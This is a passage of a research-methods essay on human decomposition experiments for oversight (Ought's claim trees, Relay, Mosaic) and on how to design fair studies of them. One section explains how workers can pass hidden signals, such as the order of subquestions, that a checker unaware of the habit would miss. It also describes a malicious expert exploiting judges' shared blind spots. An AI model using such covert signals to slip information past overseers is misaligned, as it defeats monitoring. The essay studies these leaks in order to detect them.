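Judges who all learned from the same manual probably make correlated mistakes, but the table treats their mistakes as independent. Suppose they were all taught to read the sentence before every quotation. A malicious expert who knows this can choose quotations whose meaning depends on something two sentences earlier. All three judges check the preceding sentence, find nothing wrong, and vote for the wrong answer. Shared examples, or feedback from one instructor with a blind spot, can also lead judges to make the same mistake.

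Suppose each judge is still wrong 5% of the time, but everyone who had the training gets the same 2% of nodes wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. A majority of three then gets all 42 nodes right about 38% of the time instead of 74%. Adding more judges with the same training cannot raise this above 43%, because they would get those same nodes wrong too.

Training may still be worthwhile. If it cuts judges' independent mistakes from 10% to 3% but adds a shared weakness on 1% of nodes, the tree will usually do better. However, researchers who measure only how often individual judges are right will overestimate how much voting can improve accuracy.

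Hata's study is a favorable case for majority voting. On a random sample of 1,000 items, the majority of three crowd workers agreed with the researchers' own check 98.2% of the time. When three new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, their majority matched the original decision 99.3% of the time. Agreement between old and new workers is weak evidence on its own, since new workers can repeat an old misunderstanding. The votes are credible because the researchers also checked a sample themselves. Such a check is easy when the question is whether a caption fits a picture, but judges disagree far more when they assess arguments about a text.

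### Ought's claim trees

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the most detailed study it released of how different judges assess the same node. Experts read reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert wrote a root claim, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether it was true or false, and another expert chose quotations that undermined it.

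Ought tested three versions of each case. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebutting ones. At depth 2, the expert split the claim into subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges estimated how likely one subclaim was to be true given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 of these steps on average.

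At least four people judged each step in the 49 trees that Ought analysed, which gave 2,722 judgements. To combine the judgements for a step, Ought picked a percentile and a threshold, and the step failed if the estimate at that percentile was below the threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so a step with those estimates fails if the threshold is 50%. Ought rejected the whole claim if any step failed.

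Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it looked for the settings at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
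| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The results for depths 0 and 1 include the two trees that Ought left out elsewhere.)

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, because about half the claims were false. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence and still scored 0.55, which suggests how much choosing the settings afterwards can raise a score. Depth 2 had only one more correct tree than depth 1, out of slightly fewer trees, and Ought said its results don't show whether the two depths really differ. So the study offers some evidence that judges can use quotations, but hardly any that splitting the argument further helped.

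Other settings gave worse results at depth 2. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the method misjudged 21 of the 49 trees, accepting 9 false claims and rejecting 12 true ones.

The weakest steps give the clearest sign that the judgements were related to the truth. When steps were scored at the 25th percentile, 9 of the 25 false claims had a step below 25%, compared with 1 of the 24 true claims. If the judgements were unrelated to the truth, a gap this large in the right direction would occur less than 1% of the time, though 25% is one of several cutoffs Ought could have chosen.

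#### How far the judges disagreed

People who had read the same few lines often gave estimates for the same step that ranged from very low to very high. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional mistakes, but found that people disagreed about most steps. It took this as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough to participants, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

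The judges also shared a bias towards believing claims. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including most of those with false claims. Some true claims seemed obviously true to all the judges, but no false claim seemed obviously false to all of them. The false claims seemed much more obviously false to the experts who wrote them than to the judges. Using an ordinary average would have kept this bias, however many judges took part, and Ought noted that it would have meant accepting more false claims.

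This helps to explain the strange settings at depth 2. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave, so using it counteracts the judges' readiness to believe but lets a single sceptic get a claim rejected. A tree had about 32 judgements on average. If each had a 3% chance of being mistakenly low enough to fail a step, about 62% of true claims would be rejected, close to the 14 out of 24 that were. Each additional judge also adds another chance of rejection, and Ought did not keep the number of judges constant.

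#### What Ought blamed

Ought read the trees that the method got wrong under the 25th-percentile rule and listed what contributed to each failure. Many failures had more than one cause.

| Cause | Trees | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **False claims accepted (9 trees)** | | |
| Judges missed that key evidence was absent | 8 | Rebuttals in the expert's own words; better instructions and training |
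| A step was too complex | 8 | More practice and feedback; larger trees with simpler steps |
| Quotations were ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Rebuttals in the expert's own words; training on figurative language |
| The claim was not clearly false | 3 | Several people review each claim |
| Rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 | Checks on rebuttals |
| **True claims rejected (12 trees)** | | |
| Evidence was indirect or ambiguous | 6 | Deeper trees |
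| The claim was not clearly true | 5 | Several people review each claim |
| The tree gave unclear evidence | 3 | Checks on trees |
| The claim was badly defined | 3 | Checks on trees |
| Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Checks on trees |

Most of the false claims that got through did so because of flaws in both training and protocol. In one tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film was political, that it criticised Chinese communism, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims was about being glad that the politics had spread. Judges overlooked this gap. The opposing expert could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and the review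 contained no sentence about what the argument lacked.

A judge trained to ask what is missing might have rejected the claim, and so might an untrained judge who could read a one-line objection. Banning experts from objecting in their own words therefore harms some groups of judges more than others, so the protocol's effect depends on which workers are judging.

Other failures were due more to the protocol. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The review used "rich kids" and "brats" to describe immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through the review, so the opposing expert could not fit them into 200 characters. A similar problem arose with true claims when a reviewer praised a film over two paragraphs without saying outright that it was good. Even a well-trained judge could not get that impression from a few short quotations.

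Mistakes by the experts contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims. The score meant to measure a method for checking arguments therefore depended partly on how well people had written them. None of the proposed remedies had been tested when Ought published the study, so its judgment of how much each cause contributed is informed opinion.

The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who knew the study's purpose, and they chose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Judges of root claims could read up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1, though some of the extra text was standard wording. Ought adjusted the instructions slightly during the study. Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, but Ought excluded judgements from those who said this had influenced them. Steps received unequal numbers of judgements, partly because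 Ought wanted to give participants steady work.

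## Shared habits that carry information between nodes

The judges in Ought's claim-tree study often disagreed about the same few lines of text, but people usually grow more alike the longer they work together. They settle on the same wording, order and layout, and can then understand messages that would puzzle an outsider. These shared habits, or conventions, can make a team faster and more accurate. In a decomposition experiment, they can also let workers pass each other knowledge that the rules are meant to withhold.

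### How conventions form

Psychologists study conventions with a game in which one person describes odd shapes to another. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, placed eight pairs of Stanford students on opposite sides of a screen. Both students in a pair had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. Each pair played six rounds with the same figures in about 25 minutes.

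Directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 speaking turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". The short names worked, since only 2% of placements were wrong.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested whether directors became briefer through their own practice or through something the pair shared. They gave directors a new partner after six rounds and varied what that partner had been doing during those rounds, with eight groups in each condition.

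| What the second partner had been doing | Words per figure, last round with first partner | Words per figure, first round with second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watching and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| An unrelated task in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 |
| Listening in the same room without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |

Directors who later got a complete stranger had used 40.7 words per figure in their first round. After practice with the first partner, they used about 10 fewer words when they started again with the stranger, but they added back the other 22 they had cut. The stranger's inexperience explains only some of this, because directors needed only half as many words with people who had sat silently beside them, and those people hadn't handled the cards either.

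People who had heard every name but had not seen the figures received descriptions at least as long as those strangers received. A newcomer who gets a list of a team's terms, without examples of how the team used them, might be in a similar position.

Different pairs choose different names for the same figure. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) analysed 83 pairs who played by text chat. Each pair's names became stable, but they also became less like other pairs' names. An outsider could guess some of the names, since 57% of the words in the final round had appeared in the director's first description of the same figure. The pairs also came to need less discussion, and the share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

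Conventions can also spread through a whole group. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, put 92 people into 23 groups of four, and each person played with the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter as each pair played and longer again when partners changed, but each new pair started with shorter descriptions than the last. Group members who weren't currently playing together increasingly used the same words, while different groups settled on different ones. Contractors who never message each other could similarly pick up the same habits from a shared colleague.

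These games give people quick feedback, but decomposition experiments often don't. Directors in the 83 pairs shortened a description more after their partner had chosen correctly than after a mistake. In an earlier experiment that Hawkins and colleagues cite, people repeatedly described the same figures for an imagined later reader, and their descriptions did not get shorter. A worker who never learns what happened to a subquestion they wrote has little chance to discover which abbreviations work. Conventions probably form more slowly among such workers, unless they can also talk or read each other's advice.

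People may keep a convention when they move to new material. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, had the partners in 151 pairs each describe 20 figures alone, play the game together with ten other figures, and then describe the original 20 again. Partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed became more alike. The increase was small (about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning), and the evidence that it was larger for figures resembling the ones they had discussed repeatedly was mixed. New texts stop workers from reusing remembered answers, but this result suggests they may leave a team's habits in place.

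### Three kinds of leak

A general rule, such as "Check the sentence before each quotation", applies in the same way whatever the answer to the current question is. Researchers can put it in a manual for any newcomer, and a worker who follows it reveals nothing about the particular tree. If a team does well because of such rules, those rules are part of its method.

Other habits convey information about the question at hand. In an experienced team, an unused time budget can do this. In Mosaic, the amount of time a worker passed on to a subquestion could too, since a large share might hint that the worker thought the subquestion decisive.

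Direct contamination can occur without a shared habit. A person who judges two nodes of the same tree can draw on what they read at the first when judging the second. The single-user trials in Ought's *Progress update* (2018) were the extreme case.

These leaks need different remedies. Researchers can deal with a general rule by writing it down, and with contamination by assigning people to nodes more carefully. Signals are harder to deal with because every worker may be following the rules.

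#### Four subquestions, 24 orders

Suppose the root question is whether a reviewer recommends an album. Ana has read the review's opening paragraph. She may pass on four subquestions but not her opinion. Two ask for evidence that the reviewer recommends the album, and two ask for evidence that the reviewer doesn't. Ben, who hasn't seen the paragraph, receives the subquestions with other workers' answers and has to answer the root question.

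Ana can list her four subquestions in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and a character limit doesn't restrict which one she chooses. Her choice can carry up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information. The root question has two possible answers, so one bit is enough to answer it. Half the orders begin with a subquestion about evidence for a recommendation, and half with one about evidence against. If Ana always starts with the side she thinks is more likely to be right, Ben can tell her opinion from the first line. Her choice among the 12 orders that start with that side could carry another 3.6 bits, for instance about how sure she is.

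The main problem is that someone who checks the messages without knowing the habit will see four neutral subquestions and miss the opinion. The amount of information matters less, because 400 characters of text that anyone can read can carry far more than 4.6 bits.

Suppose Ana's first impression is right 80% of the time, while Ben would be right 65% of the time if he relied only on the answers. If Ana always lists her preferred answer first and Ben picks it, he will also be right 80% of the time. Researchers would then credit the decomposition with 15 percentage points that came from one person's reading of one paragraph. Even if Ana puts her preferred answer first only nine times out of ten, Ben will still be right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

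Neither of them has to be cheating. Ana may start with whatever seems most promising, and after a few months Ben may have noticed that the first line usually wins.

How much Ben can learn depends on what the software shows him. If he sees only one subquestion, its position in the list carries at most two bits, and the order carries nothing if the software hides that position.

### What the decomposition studies found

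All three kinds of leak were possible in Ought's experiments. The published reports show how leaks could have distorted the results, but none compares accuracy with and without a particular habit or contact, so they don't show whether any distortion occurred.

In Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns at a puzzle. In the early rounds, players began marking their shared notes with square brackets and strikethroughs, which helped the next player decide what to read and what to skip. One player also remembers a document where people had planned to spend some turns only on organising the notes. These are general rules that a newcomer could learn in a minute. They couldn't reveal anything forbidden, because Relay let every player see the whole problem and only the time limit kept them from reading everything. If the marks affected the results, they probably did so by saving time.

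Mosaic's participants had more ways to influence each other, through their chat and shared strategy document. The document mostly contains general rules, but the chat is riskier because someone who had just read part of a passage could have mentioned it to a person about to judge another part. Ought does not report that anyone did.

Ought's rules also made signals more acceptable over time. In its earliest internal experiments, it asked users to hold back, for example by not using all the available time. It later let them do anything the software permitted, which made taking part simpler. Under that policy, users may choose an order that hints at the answer.

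A signal works only if the sender and the reader understand it the same way. Ought concluded that it mattered a lot for everyone to follow the same norms. Participants in Mosaic's groups had proposed some, including for what to do with leftover time, but by the end of 2018 they did not yet consistently endorse or follow them. Silent signals were therefore probably weak in these sessions, but they would be a more serious concern in the lasting team that Ought wanted to build.

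The claim-tree study has the clearest record of possible contamination. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, although each step was supposed to stand alone. Ought threw out judgements from people who said this had influenced them and, where it could, avoided assigning anyone to the same tree twice. It never showed the same person both the version of a tree with subclaims and the version without. During the study, it gave judges more specific instructions about what to do if they had seen too much.

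These precautions help, but people don't always notice when something they read earlier has influenced them. Someone who has just judged a weak subclaim may struggle to assume it is true, as the question about the root claim requires. This would make a false claim more likely to fail, but could also make a true claim fail because of one badly chosen quotation, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

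Avoiding repeats altogether would have required about 39 different judges for each review, because a tree with subclaims received about 32 judgements on average and the version without subclaims received another seven. Ought expected a larger pool of participants to reduce the problem.

### Workers who talk outside the experiment

Isolating the nodes in the software doesn't stop workers from talking elsewhere. The evidence for this comes from Mechanical Turk and other crowd work platforms, not from decomposition experiments.

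For *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues spent more than 200 hours reading Turker Nation, a forum for Mechanical Turk workers. Its largest area was for rating the people who post tasks, and members also exchanged tips and scripts. Members mostly wanted to find work that paid properly. The findings apply only to that forum, whose members were mainly American.

Gray, Suri and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, combined interviews and surveys with data from four platforms, and found that workers help each other handle paperwork, find good tasks and cope with the loneliness of the job. Some also completed tasks together. The researchers had not planned to measure this task sharing, and according to Microsoft's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions*, they learned about it only through the interviews.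 A decomposition researcher who looked only at submitted answers could easily miss it.

In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues tried to map which Mechanical Turk workers talk to each other. They paid workers $1 to choose a nickname and add links to workers they knew, which required knowing those workers' nicknames. Of 10,354 workers, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link, and 994 of these belonged to a single large network. The workers reported 5,268 links in total. The true network may be denser, since some workers who knew each other probably didn't exchange nicknames, but the task may also have created a few new contacts.

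On these figures, 20 workers drawn at random would include at least one linked pair only about 2% of the time. But workers don't arrive at random, because they find tasks through forums and friends. About 59% of those in the survey used at least one forum. If someone posts a link to a well-paid judging task, a group of acquaintances may sign up within an hour.

The content of workers' conversations matters more than whether they talk. A warning that the task takes longer than advertised does no harm. A tip that the wrong answer is usually the longer one gives workers a general rule that isn't in the researchers' manual, and it could raise accuracy without anyone following the evidence. A worker who tells a friend what the review said gives the friend information that the friend's node was not supposed to include. Researchers can ask workers how they found the task and whether they have discussed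 it, and can change the texts often enough that old answers are useless.

### A skill or hidden context

One view is that conventions are part of what the experiment should test, because splitting a question for someone else is teamwork and teams need common ways of working. Good strategies didn't emerge on their own in Ought's 2019 game, so somebody has to develop them and get everyone to use them. An experiment that prevented this would measure how well strangers work together and provide little evidence of what trained people could do. It would also be a poor model of HCH, whose workers all share the same habits.

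The opposing view is that splitting the task is meant to produce pieces that Ought's *Progress update* (2018) calls "mostly context-free", and a node that only a long-standing team member can interpret isn't free of context. The missing context is in the members' memories, which the text limit doesn't restrict. An outside supervisor who reads Ben's node would find a correct verdict that the answers Ben saw barely support.

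General rules that the researchers write down and publish are compatible with both views. The views conflict over signals about the current question, and the second view is stronger there if the experiment is about oversight. A team that relies on such signals may be able to solve the problem, but its success doesn't show that short pieces of work are enough, or that somebody can check each one separately.

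A habit can remain a problem even after the team writes it down. A newcomer could follow the written rule "List the likelier answer first" from the first day, but Ben could still infer Ana's opinion from the order of her answers. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether newcomers can learn the team's methods and whether the team's messages convey more than their text.

### Tests that tell them apart

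**Shuffling the order** is the easiest test. The software can rearrange subquestions, answers and quotations before the next worker sees them, except where one subquestion depends on the answer to another. Hawkins and colleagues did something similar in the tangram game, rearranging the figures on the screen in every trial so that nobody could refer to "the one on the left".

Workers need to know that the order is random so that the test gives a fairer estimate of what they can do without the signal. If the researchers secretly shuffle the order and Ben still trusts the first line, he will be right only half the time, although he could reach 65% by reading the answers. A secret shuffle therefore shows that a habit exists but exaggerates how much the team needs it.

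**Paraphrasing the messages** removes signals in wording and layout. Someone outside the team rewrites each message in plain language, keeping its meaning but dropping any special formatting. A language model could do this if it saw only the message. In protocols like Ought's, exact quotations must stay unchanged, so a signal in the choice of quotation would survive.

Paraphrases can also lose content. Researchers can estimate this loss by paraphrasing the messages of a new team that hasn't had time to form habits. Suppose an experienced team falls from 85% to 75% when someone paraphrases its messages, and a new team falls from 70% to 67%. About three points of the experienced team's drop are probably due to lost content, and the other seven to habits that the plain meaning doesn't capture. The estimate is rough because experienced teams may also write denser messages, which are harder to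 paraphrase.

**Bringing in a newcomer** tests whether the written method is complete. Researchers replace one member with someone who has read the manual, like the trained worker in Saunders's scheme, but has never worked with the team. If accuracy holds, the team probably doesn't depend on unwritten habits. If it falls, the newcomer may lack either those habits or practice, so the test also needs an experienced worker from another team that uses the same manual. Suppose the original team scores 85%, the team with the experienced outsider 78% and the team with the beginner 70%. The seven-point drop with the outsider suggests that the team relies on unwritten habits, and the further eight-point drop with the beginner suggests a lack of practice.

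Researchers should look at the newcomer's first few nodes. In the tangram game, directors used 30.4 words per figure in their first round with a stranger and 18.1 in the second. By the fourth round they used 8.2, the same number they had reached with their old partner. An average over a long session would hide most of the difference.

In a tree, lost conventions may also be more likely to cause wrong answers than to make messages longer. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found that errors stayed at about 2% whoever the second partner was, because directors knew they had a new partner and said more. A worker who has 400 characters and doesn't know who will read them can't adjust in this way.

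**Mixing teams** extends the comparison to everyone. Researchers train several teams separately on the same manual, then exchange members. If mixed teams do as well as intact ones, each team's private habits matter little. The exchange has to be brief, since the groups of four in the tangram game developed common wording after a few changes of partner. Mixing teams also can't reveal a leak that all the teams learned from the manual, such as a rule about order, so it doesn't replace shuffling.

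Contamination needs a separate test, because none of these four detects it. Researchers could randomly assign workers to judge either another step of the same tree or a step from a different tree before they judge the step being tested. Both groups would have had the same amount of practice, so any systematic difference between their estimates would come from what the same-tree group had read. Researchers could also ask the same-tree group whether the earlier step had influenced them, and check whether those who said no gave the same estimates as workers who had never seen it.

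## Designs that separate the protocol from the people

If a team using one protocol scores ten points higher than a team using another, its protocol may be better, but the team may also have had better readers, easier questions, more practice or better luck. Researchers can't remove these other influences, but they can write the difference in scores as the sum of the protocol's effect and the other effects, estimate how large each is likely to be, and choose a design that cancels out as many of the other effects as possible.

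### The result as a sum

score = average + protocol + worker + question + protocol–worker interaction + noise

Dana is an invented judge whose score is her chance of picking the honest answer. The average over all workers, all questions and both protocols is 70%. The protocol term is what a protocol adds or subtracts for people in general, here +4 points for decomposition and −4 for working alone. Dana reads carefully, which adds 10 points under either protocol. The question is hard, which lowers everyone's chance by 15 points. The interaction term is the effect of a protocol that is specific to Dana. Most people gain eight points from decomposition, but she gains only two, so her interaction term is −3 for decomposition and +3 for working alone. With decomposition, her chance on this question is 70 + 4 + 10 − 15 − 3 = 66%. Noise covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a ringing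 phone.

The protocol term is the average effect of decomposition over everyone the researchers might have hired and every question they might have asked. A claim that decomposition beats working alone is about this average, but a claim that it would help any competent judge also depends on the interaction, which measures how much the effect varies from person to person. If individual gains are normally distributed with a mean of eight points and a standard deviation of six, about 9% of people would do worse with decomposition.

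*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives a fuller version of this model, with added terms for questions that suit one protocol better than the other and for people who happen to be good at particular questions. It treats the experimental conditions as fixed, because researchers care about those particular conditions, and treats both the people and the questions as samples from larger groups. The simple sum works badly near 0% and 100% because it can predict scores outside that range, so researchers often apply it to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer instead.

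### Few workers and many questions

Suppose judges average 80% under each of two equally good protocols, and their individual abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points. If each protocol is tested with a separate group of five judges, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(10²/5 + 10²/5) ≈ 6.3 points from differences between judges alone. In about a third of such studies, one protocol would appear at least six points better than the other. With twenty judges per protocol, the standard error is 3.2 points.

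Extra questions reduce only the noise, so they measure more precisely how good those five people are but give no information about a sixth. The table shows the standard error of the difference when both groups answer the same questions.

| Questions per worker | 5 workers per protocol | 20 workers per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
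| 1,000 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Five workers answering 1,000 questions each will produce 5,000 answers per protocol, but the comparison between protocols will be less certain than if twenty workers answered ten each.

Researchers can easily miss this if they analyse the answers as though each came from a different person. With five workers and 200 questions, that mistake gives a standard error of 1.8 points when the true figure is 6.6. A standard test at the 5% level would then report a significant difference between two equally good protocols almost 60% of the time. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny had already described the biases that come from ignoring either people or items. In their later article, they argue that this probably explains many failed replications.

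Using too few questions causes the same problem, and adding workers doesn't fix it. Judd and colleagues mention a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge. When targets are few or very different from each other, a study can miss a real effect however many participants it has. Ought's claim-tree study used reviews by a single film critic, so adding judges could not have shown that its method works on other texts, such as contracts.

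One remedy is to divide the workers into groups and give each group its own questions. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people give 15 responses each. If everyone gets the same items, the study covers 15 items. It covers 45 if three groups of ten each get their own items, and 450 if each person does. In a game like Ought's, experts have to read a text and write a right and a wrong answer for every question, so 45 questions may be feasible when 450 are not.

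### When the unit is a team

The workers in a tree jointly produce its root answer, so the 22 participants in Ought's unfinished tree would have produced only one. People who share a trainer, a strategy document or habits tend to do well or badly together, so twenty such people provide less information about a protocol than twenty who share none of these.

The size of the loss depends on how much they share. In the example above, the variance between workers (the standard deviation squared) is 100. Suppose 30 of this belongs to the team and 70 to the individual. With twenty workers per protocol, worker and team differences now give these standard errors:

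- 3.2 points if all twenty work independently, so that nobody shares a team
- 4.7 points if they form four teams of five
- 8.2 points if they form one team of twenty

With only one team per protocol, researchers can't estimate this uncertainty from their own data, because they can't tell a good team from a good protocol. Judd and colleagues say that when groups arrive at an experiment intact, the analysis should often treat the groups as another sample, so the study needs enough groups.

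Several small teams are therefore usually better than one large one, but decomposition limits how small they can be. If nobody may judge two nodes of the same tree, a tree with 43 judgements needs 43 people. Researchers could draw a new group from a common pool for each tree and estimate each person's contribution from the many combinations. This doesn't help if the pool has developed its own habits, because it then acts as one large team.

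### Choosing a design

Researchers should at least assign workers to protocols at random, because the keenest people might otherwise choose the newer one. With only ten workers, random assignment can still leave the better readers in one group. To reduce this risk, researchers can pair people with similar qualification scores and randomly assign one of each pair to each protocol. If the scores account for half the variance between workers, good pairing lowers the standard error in the five-worker example from 6.3 to about 4.5 points. Uneven dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment.

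#### The same people under both protocols

Workers are crossed with protocol when each worker uses both protocols, and nested within protocol when each uses only one. Crossing removes the worker term from the comparison, since Dana's careful reading helps her under both protocols. The only variation left is in how much each person's score changes between protocols. If those changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, five people give a standard error of 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 points, which is lower than for forty people who each use one protocol.

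This comparison makes the small study look somewhat more precise than it is, because researchers don't know the spread of gains in advance and have to estimate it from five numbers. After allowing for that, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7.4 points for the five people and ±6.4 for the forty.

Judd and colleagues recommend crossing whenever feasible, but warn that people may carry over practice or other effects from one condition to the next, or guess what the study is about. These problems don't affect questions, so researchers can safely use the same ones under both protocols, as long as no judge sees a question twice. For example, half the judges can answer questions 1 to 25 with decomposition and 26 to 50 alone, while the other half do the reverse.

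A crossed design can also show whether some people gain more than others, but only with a lot of data per person. If a worker answers 50 questions under each protocol, the measured gain has a standard error of about 7.7 percentage points from chance alone. Five workers' measured gains could easily range from −5 to +15 points even if their true gains were the same.

#### Swapping teams

Teams can also trade protocols halfway through. In this invented example, each team works for a month under each protocol.

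| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team North | Decomposition: 84% | Direct work: 80% |
| Team South | Direct work: 66% | Decomposition: 74% |

After the first month, decomposition seems to be 18 points better, because North used it and outscored South by that much. The teams then swapped methods. North did four points better with decomposition than without it, and South did eight points better, for an average gain of six. The other 12 points of the first month's gap reflect North's greater ability.

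But these four numbers have two possible explanations. Decomposition may be worth six points to both teams, with everyone improving by two points in the second month, or nobody may have improved and decomposition may help South twice as much as North. To tell practice from a protocol–worker interaction, researchers need several teams in each order. North may also carry habits from decomposition over to direct work, which could make the gap between its two scores too small.

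#### A solo baseline

Relay had no comparison with the same programmers working alone. An experiment can fill this gap by having its workers answer some other questions on their own, provided that both methods get the same amount of labour. If a tree uses ten hours of work, comparing it with one person's hour favours the tree even if splitting the question is useless. Researchers can give one person ten hours, or have ten people work alone for an hour each and take a majority vote. The vote also benefits from ten people's independent opinions, so if the tree can't beat it, any gain over one person may come from using more people rather than from splitting the question.

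The baseline also has to fit the claim. In Ought's 2019 game, the performance of someone who reads the whole music review shows how well a judge could do at best. To test whether the questioning helps, researchers need judges who see the same two answers and the same 650 characters of text but can't ask questions.

#### Another team with the same manual

One group of researchers can run all of these designs and train everyone themselves. A replication by a different group, working only from the written manual, changes the trainers, the workers and usually the questions. It is the best test of whether the written protocol itself produces the result, although a single replication adds only one more team or set of teams. With the team variance of 30 assumed above, two teams following identical rules would differ by ten points or more about a fifth of the time.

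A lower score from the new team is therefore weak evidence against the protocol. The new team should also run the comparison protocol, since the gap between the two protocols matters more than either score. If decomposition beat direct work by 85% to 75% in the first study and by 70% to 60% in the second, its 10-point advantage held despite a large change in the workers or questions.

### Surgeons and therapists

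Surgeons face this problem when they compare a new operation with an established one. In *Statistical evaluation of learning curve effects in surgical trials*, Cook, Ramsay and Fayers (2004) discuss how improvement with practice may distort such comparisons, and propose including the learning curve in the statistical model. Trials are also hard to time. Ramsay and colleagues describe innovators who object that an early trial is biased against a technique still being developed, but who are often already convinced of its worth by the time it has stabilised.

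*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) shows how much practice can matter even when everyone does both procedures. The trial randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to keyhole surgery with or without a robot, and each participating surgeon had to perform both kinds. The main outcome, a switch to open surgery during the operation, occurred in 28 of 230 operations without the robot and 19 of 236 with it. After adjustment for surgeon and patient characteristics, the odds of switching with the robot were 0.61 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), so the trial could not show that the robot was better.

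To keep out beginners, the trial required surgeons to have done at least 30 keyhole operations for rectal cancer, including ten of each kind. But some were evidently still learning to use the robot.

| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds of switching, robotic relative to ordinary |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

The robot made practically no difference for a surgeon with 30 robotic operations, but it cut the odds by almost three quarters for one with 100. Experience of ordinary keyhole surgery had little effect, presumably because these surgeons had already mastered it. Using the same surgeons for both procedures removed differences in general ability, but not differences in how far along they were in learning each procedure.

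These estimates are rough. Only 47 operations led to a switch, and the interval for surgeons with 100 robotic operations runs from 0.08 to 0.84. The trial also did not randomize experience, so the surgeons who had used the robot most may also have had a talent for it. Still, a decomposition study could have the same problem, since its workers usually have far more practice at direct work. The ROLARR researchers could detect it only because the surgeons reported about every three months how many operations of each kind they had done, including those outside the trial.

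#### Letting people do what they know

Another remedy is to assign each patient at random to a surgeon who specialises in one operation or to a surgeon who specialises in the other. Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, explain that without this design, a trial is biased towards operation A if experts in A treat 70% of the patients in both groups and experts in B treat 30%. If the two operations are equally good, and each succeeds 90% of the time when an expert in it operates and 80% of the time otherwise, A will succeed in 87% of cases and B in 83%.

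*All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, a plan for a trial of shoulder surgery, dates the idea to 1980. Drug trials don't need it, because a drug's effect doesn't depend on who gives it.

In a decomposition experiment, each question would go at random either to people trained to split questions or to people trained to work alone. Nobody would have to use an unfamiliar method, and no practice would carry over from one method to the other. But different people would use each protocol, so the standard error in the five-worker example would go back up from 2.7 to 6.3 points.

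Medical researchers have often neglected this drawback. Cook, Elders and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, found 43 trials of this kind. Among those that reported the numbers, the median was six practitioners for one treatment and five for the other. If the standard deviation between practitioners is 10 points, the estimated difference between treatments has a standard error of about six points, however many patients they treat. Only two of the 43 trials accounted for differences between practitioners in their analysis.

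Eight of the trials randomly assigned practitioners to treatments. Some of the others followed the practitioners' preferences or usual practice, and more than half didn't report how they had assigned them. If the best surgeons prefer one operation, a trial that lets them choose will make that operation look better than it is. Few surgeons would agree to be randomly assigned a speciality, but random assignment is easier in decomposition experiments because hardly any workers arrive with experience of splitting questions. Researchers can hire forty people, randomly assign half to each kind of training, and start counting results once both groups have stopped improving.

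#### Therapist effects

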